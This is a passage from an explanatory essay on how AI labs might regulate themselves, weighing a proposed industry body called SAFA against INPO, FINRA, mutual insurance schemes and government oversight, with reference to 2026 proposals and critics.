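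Some duties for AI labs would also serve the labs' own interests. Better security protects a lab's secrets, and a warning from a rival may help it avoid an embarrassing accident. But a lab would not slow down and give up a lead worth billions of dollars just to avoid having a low grade read out to other chief executives.

None of these four efforts is a precedent for competitors holding back their main product. INPO has never told a utility how many reactors to build or how quickly. Responsible Care did not limit how much its members could produce, and the aviation team did not limit how many flights airlines could run. DNA suppliers come closest because they turn away orders, but only a few.

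Parts of INPO's method would also be hard to copy. Most of its inspectors work for, or are on loan from, other utilities, and rival labs would not let each other's engineers in. A lab that learned of a rival's low grade might also tell the rival's customers, and Altman would probably expect Anthropic to do this after its Super Bowl commercials. An AI body could instead use shared evaluators and send each grade to the lab's own directors, its insurer and a regulator, but it would lose some of the peer pressure that makes INPO effective.

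The oil spill commission had similar doubts about copying INPO. Oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear utilities, guarded it from each other and worried about antitrust claims. The commission still recommended a safety institute, but warned that it must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for nuclear power, because lobbying could damage its credibility.

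INPO is now having trouble recruiting companies that resemble AI labs. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others are start-ups, some with Silicon Valley founders, and they have not yet seen INPO save anyone money. Oklo, which has had support from Altman, hopes to join, but an adviser to another start-up said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture strong. Yet that culture developed with a powerful regulator behind it, so weakening the regulator may weaken the culture too.

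### Proposals for a standing body

Trout accepts much of the comparison with nuclear power but would begin with insurance. He proposes that the law require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own. The insurer would inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Requiring membership by law would prevent a reckless lab from opting out and might also protect safety work from antitrust claims. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. He thinks the labs' existing Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

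Insurance does not always prevent accidents, which is a difficulty for Trout's plan. American reactor owners had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and the accident still happened. Trout suggests that a mutual insurer does better than an ordinary one because its members suffer from each other's mistakes. Commercial insurance also covers only up to about $20 billion, far less than the damage in the worst cases that worry the labs.

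Most proposals in 2026 instead copied FINRA, the organisation that regulates American brokers. In April an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, proposed a similar body for catastrophic AI risks, supervised by a federal agency. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently ban a broker, who can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to the courts.

The idea spread quickly. According to a later Lawfare article, Google adopted the FINRA structure in June in its own plan for federal AI rules. Anthropic preferred FAA-style tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis published his version in July. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that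 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

FINRA is in one way a better model than INPO, because brokers compete fiercely for customers. FINRA can control them because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. Even so, a 2009 review by its own board found that it had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use that power without government supervision.

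Stan reports that the plan OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on in September is still modeled on FINRA but drops the government oversight. SAFA would therefore lack both of the features that give FINRA its authority. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how well four kinds of governance would support 20 ways of controlling AI models in use, and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Self-regulation strongly helps only one of the 20 and blocks three, which need a trusted outsider to certify that a company's evidence is genuine. The ratings assume that the industry has no independent certifier. SAFA plans to certify auditors, so it might do better, but it still would have no power over a company that refused to join.

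Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, opposes relying on such a body. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he wants rules that make labs decide in the public interest. By contrast, Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), welcomes the voluntary commitment that leading AI companies made with the White House. He sees it as a path towards an industry standard, though he notes that it leaves questions open.

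The three labs could give SAFA some of INPO's strengths without waiting for Congress. Its charter could ban lobbying, require SAFA to report lawbreaking to the authorities, and give most board seats to people with no stake in a lab. The labs could also ask their insurers to use SAFA's findings when setting premiums. None of this would replace a regulator that can close a plant or ground an airline, because a lab expelled from SAFA could still train and sell models.
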